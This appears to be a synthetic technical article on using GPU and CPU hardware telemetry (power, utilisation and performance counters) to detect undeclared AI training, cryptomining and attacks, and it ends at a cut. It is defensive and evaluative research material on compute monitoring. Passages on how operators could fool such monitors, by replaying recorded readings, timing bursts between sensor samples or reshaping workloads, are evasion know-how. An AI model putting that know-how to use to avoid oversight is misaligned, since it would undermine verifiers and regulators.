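# Hardware telemetry for detecting abnormal AI workloads

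## What hardware monitoring of AI computation is

Hardware monitoring of AI computation means working out what kind of job a chip is running from measurements of the chip, without reading the code or the data. The chips are mostly graphics processing units (GPUs), which do most of the arithmetic in modern AI. A GPU and its circuit board constantly measure power draw, temperature, clock speed, memory use and data transfers. These readings are called hardware telemetry, and on Nvidia hardware, programs can fetch them through the Nvidia Management Library (NVML). Cloud companies already collect some of this telemetry to keep their machines working properly, and researchers have proposed using it to find jobs that should not be running.

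A GPU's owner might declare that it serves a chatbot when it is doing something else. If it were training a model together with many other GPUs, its power draw would climb close to the maximum, drop for a fraction of a second and climb again, about once a second, until the run ended. If it were mining cryptocurrency, its load would stay steady at around 90%, with its memory nearly full. If someone had altered the chatbot's code to make it answer one particular question wrongly, these readings might look the same as before.

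### How AI work loads a chip

A GPU's speed is limited either by how fast its arithmetic units work or by how fast its memory can supply them with data. Which limit applies depends on how many operations a job performs for each byte it fetches. The laptop version of Nvidia's RTX 3070 can perform 20.3 trillion operations a second on 32-bit numbers and fetch 256 billion bytes a second. *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not* (2026), a study of energy use on small GPUs, gives the ratio of these rates, about 79 operations per byte, as the chip's break-even point. Work above that point is compute-bound, or limited by arithmetic speed, while work below it is memory-bound, and the arithmetic units spend part of their time waiting for data.

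Serving a chatbot involves both. In the prefill phase, the model reads the whole prompt at once. In the decode phase, it generates the reply one token (a word or piece of a word) at a time. A model weight stored in 32 bits takes four bytes to fetch. During decode for a single user, the chip uses each fetched weight for one multiplication and one addition, or half an operation per byte. During prefill of a 512-token prompt, it uses the same weight for all 512 tokens, or 256 operations per byte. Decode must also fetch the KV cache, the stored intermediate results for every earlier token. Data centres narrow the gap, but do not close it, by handling many users' requests in one batch. *HAWK* (2026), a proposal for splitting the two phases between different chips, reports that with 32 requests in a batch, one of the main decode operations kept the GPU's matrix units 35% busy and its memory 62%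 busy.

A monitor that measures only power cannot reliably tell prefill from decode. *The Cost of Context* (2026) describes prefill as drawing high power for a short time and decode as drawing less power over many steps. *AIMeter* (2025) found a similar difference in one small language model, Llama2-7b. In prefill, peak power was nearly 90 W higher than in decode, and the clock ran slower and less steadily. But on the two small devices in *Seeing is Free, Speaking is Not*, average power was about the same in both phases, because moving data also uses a lot of power. *HAWK* also reports that board power does not closely follow computational efficiency from one phase to the other. These results probably differ partly because some compare peak power and others average power, and partly because the hardware differs.

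The normal pattern for a serving GPU also depends on things its owner may not have declared. *A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) reports that total energy rises in proportion to the length of the replies, so the readings vary with how people use the service. *HyPAIC* (2026) notes that data centres commonly run prefill and decode on separate machines, so a GPU in a chatbot service may never do any decoding.

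Each training step begins with a forward pass, in which the model processes a batch of examples much as it would in prefill. A backward pass then computes how each weight contributed to the error, and an optimizer update changes the weights. Serving has neither a backward pass nor an update, so Gargiulo and Kulp (2026), in *Workload Identification with Physical Side Channels for AI Governance*, look for traces of them. They expect memory bandwidth to limit the update, because it does little arithmetic on each of many numbers. In their recordings of the current drawn by an Nvidia H200, the update generally appears as a short, deep dip between busier phases.

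The backward pass takes about twice the arithmetic of the forward pass, so training takes roughly three times as much computation per token as serving does. *Detecting Hidden ML Training With Zero-Overhead Telemetry* (Rahman and Tajdari, 2026) treats this as a physical constraint that disguising the workload cannot remove. That is right per token, but NVML does not count tokens, and a busy GPU can draw much the same power for either job. The ratio would help most if the monitor also had data on how much chatbot traffic the GPU had handled.

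A more visible trait of large training runs is that the GPUs work in step. They all compute, then all pause to exchange results. During the pause, the power draw of an Nvidia H100 falls by about 80% within milliseconds, according to *EasyRider* (2026), which presents a design for smoothing such swings. A job on 50,000 GPUs might go from 35 megawatts to 7 and back. Computing takes up 55% to 80% of each cycle in the profiling studies that *Wide-Area Power System Oscillations from Large-Scale AI Workloads* (2025) draws on, and the cycle repeats about once a second. Decode also has a rhythm, but serving software adds and removes requests at every step, so no single frequency should stand out. *Detecting AI Training in Datacentre Power* (Kimpson, Baker and Graham, 2026) simulates serving without a dominant frequency, but does not measure this in a working data centre.

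On a single GPU the difference is less clear, because prefill and the forward pass of training are nearly the same computation. Rahman and Tajdari ran 286 non-training workload configurations, chosen as difficult cases, on an H100, and 101 of them fell within training's range of operations per byte. They concluded that a detector has to track how readings change over time.

Mining is simpler because a miner repeats one type of calculation continuously. *Behavior-Based Detection of GPU Cryptojacking* (Tanana, 2024) measured three configurations of the mining program XMRig on a consumer GPU. Average load was about 92%, and its standard deviation stayed below 3.1, compared with at least 4.7 for a 3D design program and a video game. FurMark, a program for stress-testing graphics cards, had a load as steady as the miners', and only its memory use distinguished it from them. *Enhancing Edge AI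 System Security with a Stacked Hardware Security Controller* (Benda, Kurshan and Franzon, 2026) reports 0% utilisation for mining, but its miner was a stand-in that used the same matrix multiplication as its "training" job. Tanana's figures are therefore the better guide, even though they come from one card.

### What counts as abnormal

A workload is abnormal only relative to a baseline. A deep power dip once a second is abnormal on the chatbot GPU but expected on a GPU that its owner has declared for training, where the absence of dips would be abnormal.

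People want to catch four kinds of abnormality, which differ mainly in who is at fault. In unauthorised use, somebody runs work on a chip without permission, as in cryptojacking, the usual example, where they mine cryptocurrency on other people's machines. In undeclared training, the person running the chip is allowed to use it but has misreported the work to a provider or regulator. This matters because rules on large training runs are hard to enforce if nobody can recognise one. An attack on the computation corrupts a permitted job or steals from it. Faults such as overheating, failing memory and slow network links have no culprit.

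Attacks are the most varied of these. *Security Verification of Microelectronic Systems with Integrated AI Accelerators* (Islam, Tabassum and colleagues, 2025) lists tampering with input or training data, copying a model by querying it repeatedly, eavesdropping on power or electromagnetic emissions, and forcing errors through voltage, clock signals or lasers. Several of these should barely change how much work a chip does. Poisoned training data, for instance, goes through the same operations as clean data. The paper also describes attacks by one customer on another who shares the same accelerator, after which the victim's model keeps working and misclassifies only the inputs the attacker chose.

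Other attacks are easier to see. Benda and colleagues logged NVML readings on an Nvidia L40S while a program imitated RowHammer, an attack that accesses rows of memory repeatedly until bits in neighbouring rows flip. The GPU was fully utilised, as it was in their training job, but drew 237 W instead of the 349 W drawn in training. A program that only copied data out of the GPU drew 34 W, less than the 45 W of an idle card. These gaps are large, but the comparison favours detection because the "training" was only a loop of matrix multiplications. The card's memory-error counters also stayed at zero throughout, so the readings reflect the hammering but give no sign that it corrupted memory. Benda and colleagues accept that hardware readings may miss silent backdoors and other threats that use few resources.

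An anomaly can also be harmless. Any load that rises and falls at the pace of training triggers the detector that Kimpson and colleagues designed, even if no model is being trained. A new version of the chatbot, or a week in which users paste in long documents, would also change the readings. Overheating GPUs and congested links can slow a training run by tens of percent, for tens of seconds to hours. A detector for undeclared training has to tolerate these slowdowns, which a fault detector is meant to find.

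### Who watches whom

How far a monitor can trust its readings depends on what the other side controls.

A cloud provider monitors its tenants, the customers who rent computing time. Tenants control their own programs but not the host machine's operating system or hardware, so they can change the GPU's workload but cannot falsify its measurements. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) reports that providers already collect power and network data for whole clusters, and that some collect utilisation figures for individual machines. By design, providers cannot see tenants' code or data. The paper proposes that large customers declare what they intend to run, and that the provider compares the declaration with the observed workload and follows up unclear cases. A tenant could disguise a workload by reshaping it, though this would probably slow it down. They could also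 split a training run among several providers so that each sees only part of it.

A verifier is an outside party, such as a regulator or a treaty inspector, that checks an operator who runs the hardware and controls all of its software. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) is about verifying governments, including those determined to conceal what they are doing, under rules that cover thousands of chips over months. It divides the task into confirming that declared uses are what the operator claims and that there are no undeclared ones. For both, it considers security features inside the chip, external devices such as power meters, and human sources such as whistleblowers.

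Gargiulo and Kulp point out that such an operator could record the NVML readings of an authorised job and replay them while another job runs, so they give the verifier its own current probe. Rahman and Tajdari's results assume that nobody can switch off or forge the readings. That assumption is reasonable for a tenant, but for an operator it holds only if some protected mechanism in the hardware enforces it.

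In the remaining case, a chip owner is trying to detect an intruder. The owner wants accurate readings and has physical access to the machine, but the intruder may control the operating system. Some mining malware goes idle when the user opens Task Manager, the Windows tool that lists running programs. Benda and colleagues propose putting the monitor in a separate layer of silicon stacked on the chip, where a compromised operating system cannot reach it. Their experiment tested the signals but not this isolation, because it read them through NVML with ordinary user rights.

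*Detecting Covert Cryptomining using HPC* (Gangwal et al., 2019) notes that a cryptocurrency miner could add arbitrary operations to disguise its hardware footprint, but each one would lower the mining rate and therefore the profit. Operators who hide AI training face a similar trade-off, though a government may care less about the added expense than a criminal miner does.

### Two ways to detect, and how to score them

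A detector usually takes a short stretch of readings, called a window, and produces one result for it. There are two main ways to build a detector.

A classifier learns from labelled examples of both permitted and unwanted work. Rahman and Tajdari's classifier takes nine NVML readings once a second, computes 166 summary statistics for each window (averages, spreads, repeating patterns) and combines the votes of 400 decision trees. Tanana's applies a few hand-set rules to load and memory. Classifiers tend to do well on the kinds of misuse they have examples of, but their behaviour on other kinds is hard to predict.

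A one-class model learns only from permitted work and flags whatever departs from it, so nobody has to predict what an attacker will try. For the chatbot GPU, that would mean recording some weeks of ordinary service and raising an alarm when the readings leave the usual range. However, the model flags software updates as well as intrusions and cannot identify the cause of an alarm. It also learns to treat misuse as normal if the misuse was already under way when the recording began.

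The same few measures apply to both. Tanana tried his rules on ten further mining configurations and five legitimate programs, with this result:

| | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mining configurations | 8 | 2 | 10 |
| Legitimate programs | 1 | 4 | 5 |

The detector flagged 8 of 10 abnormal cases, a detection rate of 80%, and 1 of 5 legitimate cases, a false-positive rate of 20%. The false alarm was PassMark, another benchmark program, and the two missed miners kept varying their load between 60% and 90%. Both rates are very uncertain because the samples are so small. A standard 95% confidence interval runs from about 44% to 97% for the detection rate, and from below 1% to about 72% for the false-positive rate.

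Neither rate shows how many of a monitor's alarms will be right, because that also depends on how common the misuse is. Eight of Tanana's nine alarms were right, but two thirds of his samples were miners. If only ten machines in a fleet of 1,000 were mining, the same rates would give 8 correct alarms and 198 false ones. Similarly, Heim and colleagues say that research classifiers with 95% accuracy may still be wrong too often when an error means reporting an innocent customer to a regulator.

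Rahman and Tajdari report a detection rate of 98.9% and a false-positive rate of 3.06%, both per 30-second window. A GPU produces 2,880 such windows a day. If the chatbot GPU had that average false-positive rate, it would set off about 88 false alarms a day, so a usable system would have to combine many windows into one decision.

Most detectors produce a score and raise an alarm when it exceeds a threshold. A lower threshold catches more misuse but also flags more legitimate work. Rahman and Tajdari expect a regulator looking for covert training to set it low, and a cloud provider, which has to keep its customers, to set it high. Kimpson and colleagues instead start by fixing the false alarm rate at 1%, with the declared workload as the null hypothesis. At that rate, their detector catches at least 96% of simulated training runs when the operator makes no attempt to hide them.

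All of these numbers depend on how far the test differs from the data used to build the detector. A held-out test uses a workload, chip or disguise absent from that data. Without such a test, a detector can score well by recognising particular jobs from the data. In Rahman and Tajdari's experiments, the classifier caught every disguise that had examples in its training data. When they withheld one family of disguises at a time, the average detection rate for the hardest family was 42.6%.

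## The signals that chips provide

A detector can use only the chip measurements that software can read. The easiest signals to get, such as power, describe the whole board. More detailed signals describe individual parts of the chip, but collecting them usually adds more overhead, and fewer people have permission to read them.

### Board readings

NVML provides utilisation, memory use, power, temperature, clock speeds and traffic over PCIe, the link between a GPU and the rest of its machine. *Part-time Power Measurements* (Yang, Adámek and Armour, 2023) notes that reading power through NVML needs no administrator rights, so a tenant can do it as easily as a provider.

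Utilisation is the easiest of these figures to misread. NVIDIA's *NVML API Reference Guide* (2025) defines it as the percentage of the last sample period in which at least one kernel was running. A kernel is a single program launched on a GPU, such as one matrix multiplication, and the sample period lasts between a sixth of a second and a second. An H100 has 132 processor blocks, called streaming multiprocessors (SMs), so a kernel that ran continuously on one of them would give a utilisation of 100% even if the other 131 were idle. Memory utilisation can mislead in a similar way, because it measures the share of time in which something was reading or writing the memory, not how full the memory is.

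The standard power reading on an H100 is an average over the preceding second for the whole board, including the memory chips. *Architectural Trade-offs in the Energy-Efficient Era* (2026), a study of power limits on the H100 and H200, also recorded memory power separately and treated the rest as processor power. That split could help a detector, because total power combines the power used for arithmetic with the power used to move data.

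NVML also has a counter of the total energy the GPU has used. A monitor can read it twice and subtract to get the energy the counter recorded in between, with no gaps. *Characterization of Request and Token Energy Costs for LLM Inference Workloads* (2026) uses this counter because one-second power averages cannot resolve short decode phases.

Reading NVML takes little compute, but collection tools tend to do it infrequently. The command-line tool nvidia-smi, which comes with the driver, reports only once by default. If a user asks it to keep reporting but gives no interval, it reports every five seconds, according to Arch Linux's manual page *nvidia-smi*. *DCGM Metrics*, from the documentation for the cluster setup toolkit Omnia, gives a default of ten seconds for both Nvidia and AMD hardware. These intervals are short enough to track temperature, which changes slowly, but far too long to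 capture the rhythm of a training step.

The usual tools do not expose every sensor. *New plugin unlocks granular VRAM temperature tracking on Nvidia RTX 50-series GPUs* (Liu, 2026) reports that hobbyists found a way to monitor the temperature of every memory module on these consumer cards.

### Activity counters

A performance counter is a register in the chip that counts internal events, such as cycles in which a particular unit was working. On data-centre GPUs, operators usually read these counters through Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM). NVIDIA's *Profiling* page for DCGM defines the main ones:

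- SM activity is the share of time in which an SM had at least one group of threads assigned to it, averaged over all SMs. Threads that are waiting for memory count as active.
- Tensor activity is the share of cycles in which the tensor cores, the units that multiply matrices, were working. Separate counters cover ordinary arithmetic on 64-, 32- and 16-bit numbers.
- Memory activity is the share of cycles in which data moved to or from the GPU's memory. In practice it peaks at about 80%.
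- PCIe and NVLink traffic are rates in bytes per second. NVLink is Nvidia's direct connection between GPUs.

These counters resolve much of the ambiguity in NVML's utilisation figure. The kernel that kept one SM busy would show SM activity below 1%. Tensor activity is especially useful for recognising AI. Pedersen, Ahn and colleagues (2026) explain in *Instant GPU Efficiency Visibility at Fleet Scale* that an SM in an H100 can do 4,096 16-bit operations per cycle in its tensor cores, but only 256 32-bit operations in its other arithmetic units. Efficient AI work therefore has to use the tensor cores. A miner that computes hashes with integer instructions would leave the tensor cores almost idle, even at full utilisation.

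A single average can have several causes. Tensor activity of 20% could result from a fifth of the SMs working at full capacity, all of them working at a fifth of capacity, or all of them working at full capacity for a fifth of the time. A serving GPU with gaps between requests and a badly tuned training job could both produce this figure.

Pedersen and colleagues, who work at Nvidia, combine tensor activity with clock speed to estimate how much arithmetic a GPU is doing:

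estimated share of peak = tensor activity × (current clock ÷ maximum clock)

Suppose an H100's tensor cores are active for 60% of cycles and the clock is at 1,400 MHz, while the maximum for these cores is 1,830 MHz. The chip's estimated throughput is 0.60 × 1,400 ÷ 1,830, or 46% of peak. The H100's peak is 989 trillion 16-bit operations a second, so this is about 454 trillion. Adding up such estimates over time and across chips would approximate the total computation in a training run. However, tensor activity does not depend on the number format, and an H100 does twice as many operations per cycle on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, so a verifier who did not know the format could be wrong by a factor of two.

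To test the estimate, Pedersen and colleagues ran 500 matrix multiplications of random shapes for each combination of chip and number format. On the H100, the average error was between 1.6 and 3.5 percentage points. Most of the error came from padding. The software rounds matrices up to fixed tile sizes, so the chip does more work than the mathematics requires. Correcting for padding reduced the average error to at most half a percentage point.

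On 608 real training jobs, the estimate agreed less closely with the efficiency that the training software reported. The correlation was 0.53, or 0.78 without the 82 jobs whose software had miscounted its own operations. One job on 288 GPUs had reported 54% of peak when the counters gave 26%. With the formula corrected, its reported figure fell to 18%. The counters were therefore closer to the truth than the job's original report, though still 8 percentage points too high. This miscount was accidental, but a monitor could use the same comparison to catch a deliberate misreport of that size.

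DCGM reads its counters once a second by default and can read them as often as every 100 ms. Nvidia describes the overhead as low, but reading the counters requires administrator rights, and a GPU cannot always read all of them at once. Nvidia's T4 can read tensor activity and SM activity together, but it must read the counters for 64-bit and 16-bit arithmetic separately from those two. DCGM automatically switches between groups of counters and estimates the values it misses by sampling. If someone requests readings too often during this switching, DCGM returns zeros, which a detector could mistake for an idle chip.

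Since the Hopper generation, which includes the H100, NVML has offered many of the same counters directly. In *Leveraging NVML GPM for NVIDIA GPU Monitoring*, Wassermann, Dollenbacher and colleagues (2026) collected them once a minute for four weeks on 52 machines with four H100s each. Power correlated more strongly with SM activity (0.95) than with NVML's ordinary utilisation figure (0.79).

Wassermann and colleagues also found that this interface can misstate SM activity, because it measures activity as a share of clock cycles and an idle GPU lowers its clock. If a GPU worked at 1,980 MHz for 30 seconds and then sat idle at 345 MHz for another 30, the busy half would account for 85% of the cycles. When they compared the raw figures with a profiler's on a chemistry program and several standard benchmarks, SM activity was off by 28 percentage points on average. Correcting for clock speed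 and idle time reduced the error to 2.3 points.

### Memory errors, voltage and traffic inside the chip

Data-centre GPUs store extra bits with their data so that they can detect and often correct flipped bits. NVML counts these errors by location. An older definition in its source code, hosted by Chromium, lists each of the two cache levels, the main GPU memory and the registers as separate locations. The chip can also replace a faulty row of memory with a spare. Datadog, a monitoring company, lists DCGM fields that count the rows replaced after correctable and uncorrectable errors and show whether a replacement has failed.

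Memory error counts are running totals, so a monitor can read them every few minutes without missing an error. NVIDIA (2026) recommends that operators use them to find parts that are about to fail. However, they contain little information about the workload, and they would not register a wrong result from an arithmetic unit.

Voltage changes much faster than anything NVML or DCGM reports. A 2026 article by Siemens and the chip-design company Movellus describes AI chips whose current demand rises by hundreds of amps within nanoseconds, which makes the supply voltage dip. Movellus's on-chip droop detector measures the voltage continuously and sends a signal when it crosses a set threshold. Chip designers want the detector mainly to reduce safety margins, but tampering with the voltage to force errors should also trigger it.

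Engineers cannot identify the cause of a voltage dip from the dip alone. Siemens sells functional monitors for this purpose, which are small circuits that track the traffic between a chip's cores and its memory without interrupting the workload. Engineers can configure them to record only certain kinds of traffic. The two companies connected both parts in a demonstration. When the voltage crossed the threshold, the functional monitors saved a record of what the cores and the interconnect were doing before and after.

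The companies tested the approach on a reprogrammable chip with two small processor cores, not on an AI accelerator. The voltage dips coincided with traffic peaks, but the article gives no figures for overhead or accuracy. The approach has to be part of the chip's design, so nobody can add it to GPUs already in use.

### AMD accelerators

AMD provides similar board readings, but its energy counters are faster. *Fine-Grained Power and Energy Attribution on AMD GPU/APU-Based Exascale Nodes* (McDaniel, Jantz and colleagues, 2026) tested the MI250X GPUs in the Frontier supercomputer and the MI300A chips in a smaller system. Both chips update their energy counters every millisecond. Dividing the change in energy by the time between two readings gives a nearly instantaneous power figure.

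The chips' own power readings are much slower. McDaniel and colleagues ran a program that alternated between one second of full load and one second of rest. The averaged power reading on the MI250X takes a few seconds to climb from idle to full power, so it never reached full power during the test. The equivalent reading on the MI300A took about half a second. Power calculated from the energy counter followed the load closely on both chips.

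The MI250X and MI300A each report a single energy total, with no breakdown by component. The MI250X contains two separate processors, so a monitor cannot use power readings to determine which one did the work. The MI300A combines a CPU, a GPU and memory in one package.

The available readings depend on how the operator has set up the machine. AMD's *List of Available Metrics* separates the readings available to a hypervisor, the software that runs virtual machines, from those available to an operating system running directly on the hardware. Both can read the activity of individual compute cores, but the hypervisor cannot read the share of the chip that each process occupies. A cloud provider that rents out virtual machines could therefore see that the cores were busy without seeing which of the tenant's processes were using them.

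In McDaniel and colleagues' tests, collecting these readings slowed the workload by less than 1% if they reserved some CPU cores for the task. Their software read 24 sensors on each machine and could not keep up with the one-millisecond updates. On the MI250X, it began to miss changes when a full load cycle took less than about 4 ms.

### Why profilers are not monitors

Existing profilers such as Nvidia's Nsight Compute reveal far more about a GPU program than DCGM does. For every kernel, Nsight Compute can record the mix of instructions, the traffic at each level of memory and the reasons why threads were waiting. These figures still need careful reading because, as *Dissecting GPU Utilization for LLM Inference on Nvidia Hopper* (2026) points out, quantities with nearly the same name have different denominators. For example, one measure of occupancy divides by the most threads the hardware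 could hold, while another divides by the most that the particular kernel could use.

The detail that profilers provide should make a training step easier to recognise. But a monitor has to run continuously, barely slow the workload, work without the workload's cooperation, and be protected from interference by the software it watches. Profilers meet all four requirements poorly because they are tools for engineers studying their own programs.

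The main obstacle is the small number of hardware counters that a GPU can collect at once. NVIDIA's *Profiling Guide* describes how Nsight Compute works around it:

1. It divides the requested measurements into groups small enough to collect together.
2. It saves all the GPU memory that the kernel can access.
3. It runs the kernel, collects the first group and works out which parts of memory the kernel changed.
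4. It restores those parts and runs the kernel again for the next group, repeating this until it has everything.

If one group of counters is enough, the profiler doesn't need to save and restore memory. Otherwise, the overhead grows with the amount of memory the kernel writes. An optimizer update rewrites every weight in the model, so the profiler would have to restore all of them before each repeat. If the GPU's memory is already full, the profiler sends the saved copy to the host machine over a slower link. Kernels that need a reply from the host while they run typically hang when repeated, because the host replies only the first time.

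The profiler can instead rerun the whole application for each group of measurements. That requires the application to behave identically each time, which a chatbot answering live users will not do.

Profiling also needs the tenant's cooperation. Nsight Compute starts the application itself and inserts its own measurement library into the process. A tenant trying to hide a workload could refuse to launch it through Nsight Compute, or interfere with the library, which runs inside the tenant's own program. Cooperation is hard to get even within one company. Pedersen and colleagues found that only about 20% of the workloads in a group of Nvidia's internal clusters reported their efficiency, because each team had to add the reporting code itself.

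Debug ports, which engineers use to inspect a chip's internal state during development, have similar problems. Inspection often involves halting the chip, which interrupts the owner's work. Manufacturers also commonly lock the ports on finished products, because anyone who could use them might also read secrets or change the program.

Nvidia's Data Center GPU Manager (DCGM) runs continuously with little overhead and needs nothing from the application. However, it is software on the monitored machine, so anyone with administrator rights can stop it. Collection can also stop for legitimate reasons. DCGM and Nvidia's profilers compete for the same counters, so Nvidia tells engineers to pause DCGM's collection before they profile a program. The pause affects every GPU managed by the same DCGM service, and the readings are blank until someone resumes collection. A monitoring system would need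 a rule for how many blank readings to accept.

The H100's confidential-computing mode, which keeps the owner of a machine from reading a tenant's data, disables all of the GPU's performance counters. NVIDIA says this is because an attacker could use them as a side channel, inferring secret data from the pattern of activity. A separate developer mode allows profiling, but according to ACM Queue, the GPU's attestation report, a signed statement of its configuration, shows when this mode is on. A provider whose tenants use confidential computing therefore cannot rely on a detector built on tensor activity.

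CPU makers face the same choice. Weissteiner, Rauscher and colleagues write in *TEEcorrelate* that Intel restricts performance counters for protected workloads, which limits anomaly detection, while AMD lets the host read them, which exposes the workloads to side-channel attacks. They propose a compromise that keeps some of the information available.

### How slow readings hide short events

Suppose an H100 runs a training job at 700 W, its maximum rated power, and drops to 140 W for 50 ms once a second while it exchanges results with other GPUs. An instrument that measured power every millisecond would clearly show this 80% drop, as in *EasyRider*.

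A monitor that reads NVML's one-second average would see this instead:

(0.95 × 700 W) + (0.05 × 140 W) = 672 W

Every reading would be 672 W, because every one-second period contains one dip. The deep, regular drops would appear as a constant 4% reduction, and a GPU drawing a steady 672 W would produce the same record.

Nvidia also offers an "instant" power reading, but on the H100 it covers only 25 ms. If the monitor read it at random moments, once a second on average, about 7.5% of the readings would overlap the dip and the rest would show 700 W. Readings at regular one-second intervals can be worse. If each training step took exactly one second, the monitor would sample the same point in every step and catch the dip every time or never. If each step took 1.1 seconds, it would catch the dip at most once every 11 seconds, which would make the GPU appear to follow a much slower cycle, an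 effect called aliasing.

A monitor has to take more than two readings per cycle to capture a repeating pattern. Rahman and Tajdari read NVML once a second, so they could not capture the cycle of training steps shorter than two seconds. Their detector had to rely on averages and slower changes.

Faster polling helps only if the chip produces new values fast enough. Yang and colleagues measured how often Nvidia GPUs update their power readings and how much time each reading covers. McDaniel and colleagues did the same for AMD. The last column of this table applies their timings to the 50 ms dip, assuming that the monitor fetches every new value:

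| Reading | New value every | Time covered | What a 50 ms dip looks like |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nvidia V100, power | 20 ms | 10 ms | at least two readings at full depth |
| Nvidia A100 power, H100 "instant" power | 100 ms | 25 ms | full depth 25% of the time, partial 50%, missed 25% |
| Nvidia RTX 3090, "instant" power | 100 ms | 100 ms | half depth in one reading, or shallower in two |
| Nvidia H100, standard power | 100 ms | 1 s | 4% lower for about a second |
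| AMD MI250X, energy counter | 1 ms | 1 ms | about 50 readings at full depth |

The older V100 would show the dip more reliably than the A100 or H100. DCGM's counters, read every 100 ms, would behave like the RTX 3090 because they average over the whole interval. A dip could not fall into a gap between readings, but it would look shallower than it was.

Some events are too short for all of these sensors. *Minos* (Jain, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) cites an industry specification that lets a 700 W accelerator draw up to twice its rated power for up to 20 microseconds. The GPU's power-control firmware adjusts the chip roughly once a millisecond, which is too slow to limit such spikes, so separate hardware has to do it. A detector for undeclared training can ignore the spikes because training steps last much longer, but a detector for voltage attacks may have to account for them.

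### How accurate the power readings are

Researchers used Nvidia's power readings for years without checking them closely. Yang and colleagues reviewed seven studies that relied on the readings, and five did not describe how they took them. They then tested more than 70 GPUs from 12 generations with a program that switched between high and low load at controlled intervals. For about 20 of the GPUs, they also put an external meter between the power supply and the GPU.

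Nvidia claimed in its documentation that power readings were accurate to within 5 W. Yang and colleagues found that the error was proportional to power and usually within 5%, or 35 W at 700 W. The error varied even among cards of the same model, probably because of small differences in the resistors that measure current. For any one card, though, the relationship between reported and true power was almost perfectly linear.

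A detection rule such as "training draws more than 600 W" might work on one card and fail on another of the same model, so comparing a card with its own past behaviour is much safer. Some differences in power, such as the one between Benda and colleagues' simulated attack and their training job, are large enough to detect despite the error.

Timing caused larger errors. On the A100 and H100, the sensor measures power for only 25 ms of every 100 ms. When Yang and colleagues ran the same kernel four times in a row on an A100, the reported power ranged from 80 W to 200 W, depending on which part of the run the sensor measured. When the load also repeated every 100 ms, the standard deviation of the error in measured energy reached 30%. They reduced it to below 5% by inserting short delays into the workload so that the sensor measured different parts of it. A monitor cannot add such delays because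 it does not control the workload. An operator could schedule bursts of work to fall between the readings, although Yang and colleagues found no way to control when the sensor starts measuring.

Tests on newer hardware give mixed results. *PowerSensor3* (2025) compared its open-source power meter with NVML on an RTX 4000 Ada, a workstation card released in 2023. NVML's instantaneous reading matched the meter reasonably well overall but missed the dips between phases of a kernel. The standard averaged reading was useless for measuring a single kernel. On AMD's W7700, the built-in energy readings closely matched the meter.

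McDaniel and colleagues compared the energy counters in AMD's data-centre chips with separate sensors on the machine's circuit board. On Frontier, the chips' figures were consistently about 9% lower. The researchers had expected a gap of 5% to 10%, because the board sensors measure the electricity before a final voltage conversion that wastes some of it. The board sensors are accurate only to within 5% on that machine, so the comparison can rule out only large errors. They are a useful cross-check because they are independent of the GPU's own sensors, although software on the machine still reads both through the same operating system.

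External meters would settle such questions, but they require extra equipment for every machine and, as *Evaluating MFU as a Proxy for GPU Power for Energy-Aware Simulation* (2026) notes, do not scale easily to large clusters. That paper treats the built-in readings as the true values after checking two devices against power at the wall. *Matching Workloads to Blackwell* (2026) likewise uses NVML for Nvidia's B200 and B300, reading power 20 times a second on one GPU out of eight and assuming that the other seven drew about the same. If Yang and colleagues' 5% error also applied to the B300, it would be 55 W at the chip's rated 1,100 W. Their results for older chips don't show whether it does, because Nvidia has changed both the sensors and the averaging between generations, and has sometimes changed the averaging on existing cards with a driver update.

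## Re-tests of malware detection from processor counters

Security researchers reported good results from using performance counters to detect malware on ordinary processors (CPUs). Other teams repeated the work under stricter conditions and found serious problems, most of which could also affect a detector that monitors GPUs.

CPU counters record events such as completed instructions, cache misses (requests for data that is not in the chip's fast local memory) and mispredicted branches (wrong guesses about which instruction comes next). The CPUs in these studies could count more than 100 kinds of event, but only a few at once, typically four on Intel chips and six on AMD chips.

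### The original proposal

*On the Feasibility of Online Malware Detection with Performance Counters* (Demme, Maycock and colleagues, 2013) led to much of the later research, though the malware researcher Botacin notes that it is hard to say who had the idea first. The paper started from a weakness of antivirus software, which looks for known strings of code that malware authors can rewrite to avoid a match. The rewritten malware still has to do the same job. For example, a program that secretly logs a phone's location must switch on the GPS, wait for a signal, decode it, store the result and send it somewhere. Demme and colleagues expected these phases to leave similar patterns in the counters however the author rewrote the code.

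The researchers collected 503 malicious and 210 legitimate programs, mostly for Android. On an Android test board, their software interrupted the processor every 25,000 cycles to read six counters. They gave the readings to several standard classifiers, including decision trees and a nearest-neighbour method, which labels a new example according to the most similar examples in the training data. If a malware family had several variants, they trained the classifiers on some and tested them on the others. They also tested the classifiers on legitimate apps that were not in the training data.

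Individual readings caused too many false alarms, so the study combined all the readings from each thread (a single strand of a running program) into one verdict. With the false-positive rate at 10% or less, the detection rate varied widely by malware family. The classifier flagged 97% of the threads from AnserverBot but only two of the eight from DogWars.

The detection rate across all 37 families combined was 93%. However, AnserverBot accounted for 83% of the malicious threads in the test, and the combined rate for the other 36 families was 77%. The classifier caught every thread in seven families, but six of those had only one variant, so the test used another run of a program it had been trained on. The legitimate activity also came mostly from one source, an Android system program, and the results were worse without it.

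Demme and colleagues also tried to detect rootkits, which hide an intruder by altering what the operating system reports. This was harder because a rootkit changes the behaviour of other programs only slightly. In their tests, they detected every cache side-channel attack, in which one program infers another's secrets from how the two compete for the cache, without any false alarms. However, Zhu, Yarom and colleagues (2024), in *SoK*, reviewed proposals for detecting side-channel attacks with counters and concluded that most of the promising results were unlikely to hold up in realistic use.

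### How data leaks between windows

Cutting recordings into windows can spoil a held-out test without the researcher noticing.

Suppose a researcher records ten programs for a minute each, five of them malicious, and cuts every recording into 60 one-second windows. She randomly picks 60 of the 600 windows for testing and trains a classifier on the other 540. On average, each program has 54 windows in the training data and six in the test data. Windows from the same run look alike because they share a program, an input file and background activity on the computer. A nearest-neighbour classifier can match each test window to another window from the same run and copy its label.

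This classifier could score close to 100% even if the researcher had assigned the labels by tossing a coin, but it would do no better than guessing on an eleventh program. To prevent this error, called data leakage, she would have to assign each whole program to either the fitting data or the test data before cutting up the recordings. For a GPU monitor, that would mean keeping all the windows from one training job together, and preferably all the windows from jobs that train the same model.

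### The 2018 re-test

Zhou, Gupta and colleagues (2018), in *Hardware Performance Counters Can Detect Malware*, reviewed eight earlier studies and looked for five faults:

- collecting data with slow software tools instead of the counters
- running the programs in virtual machines
- testing on programs that were also in the fitting data
- checking the results on too few different splits of the data
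- using fewer than 1,000 programs

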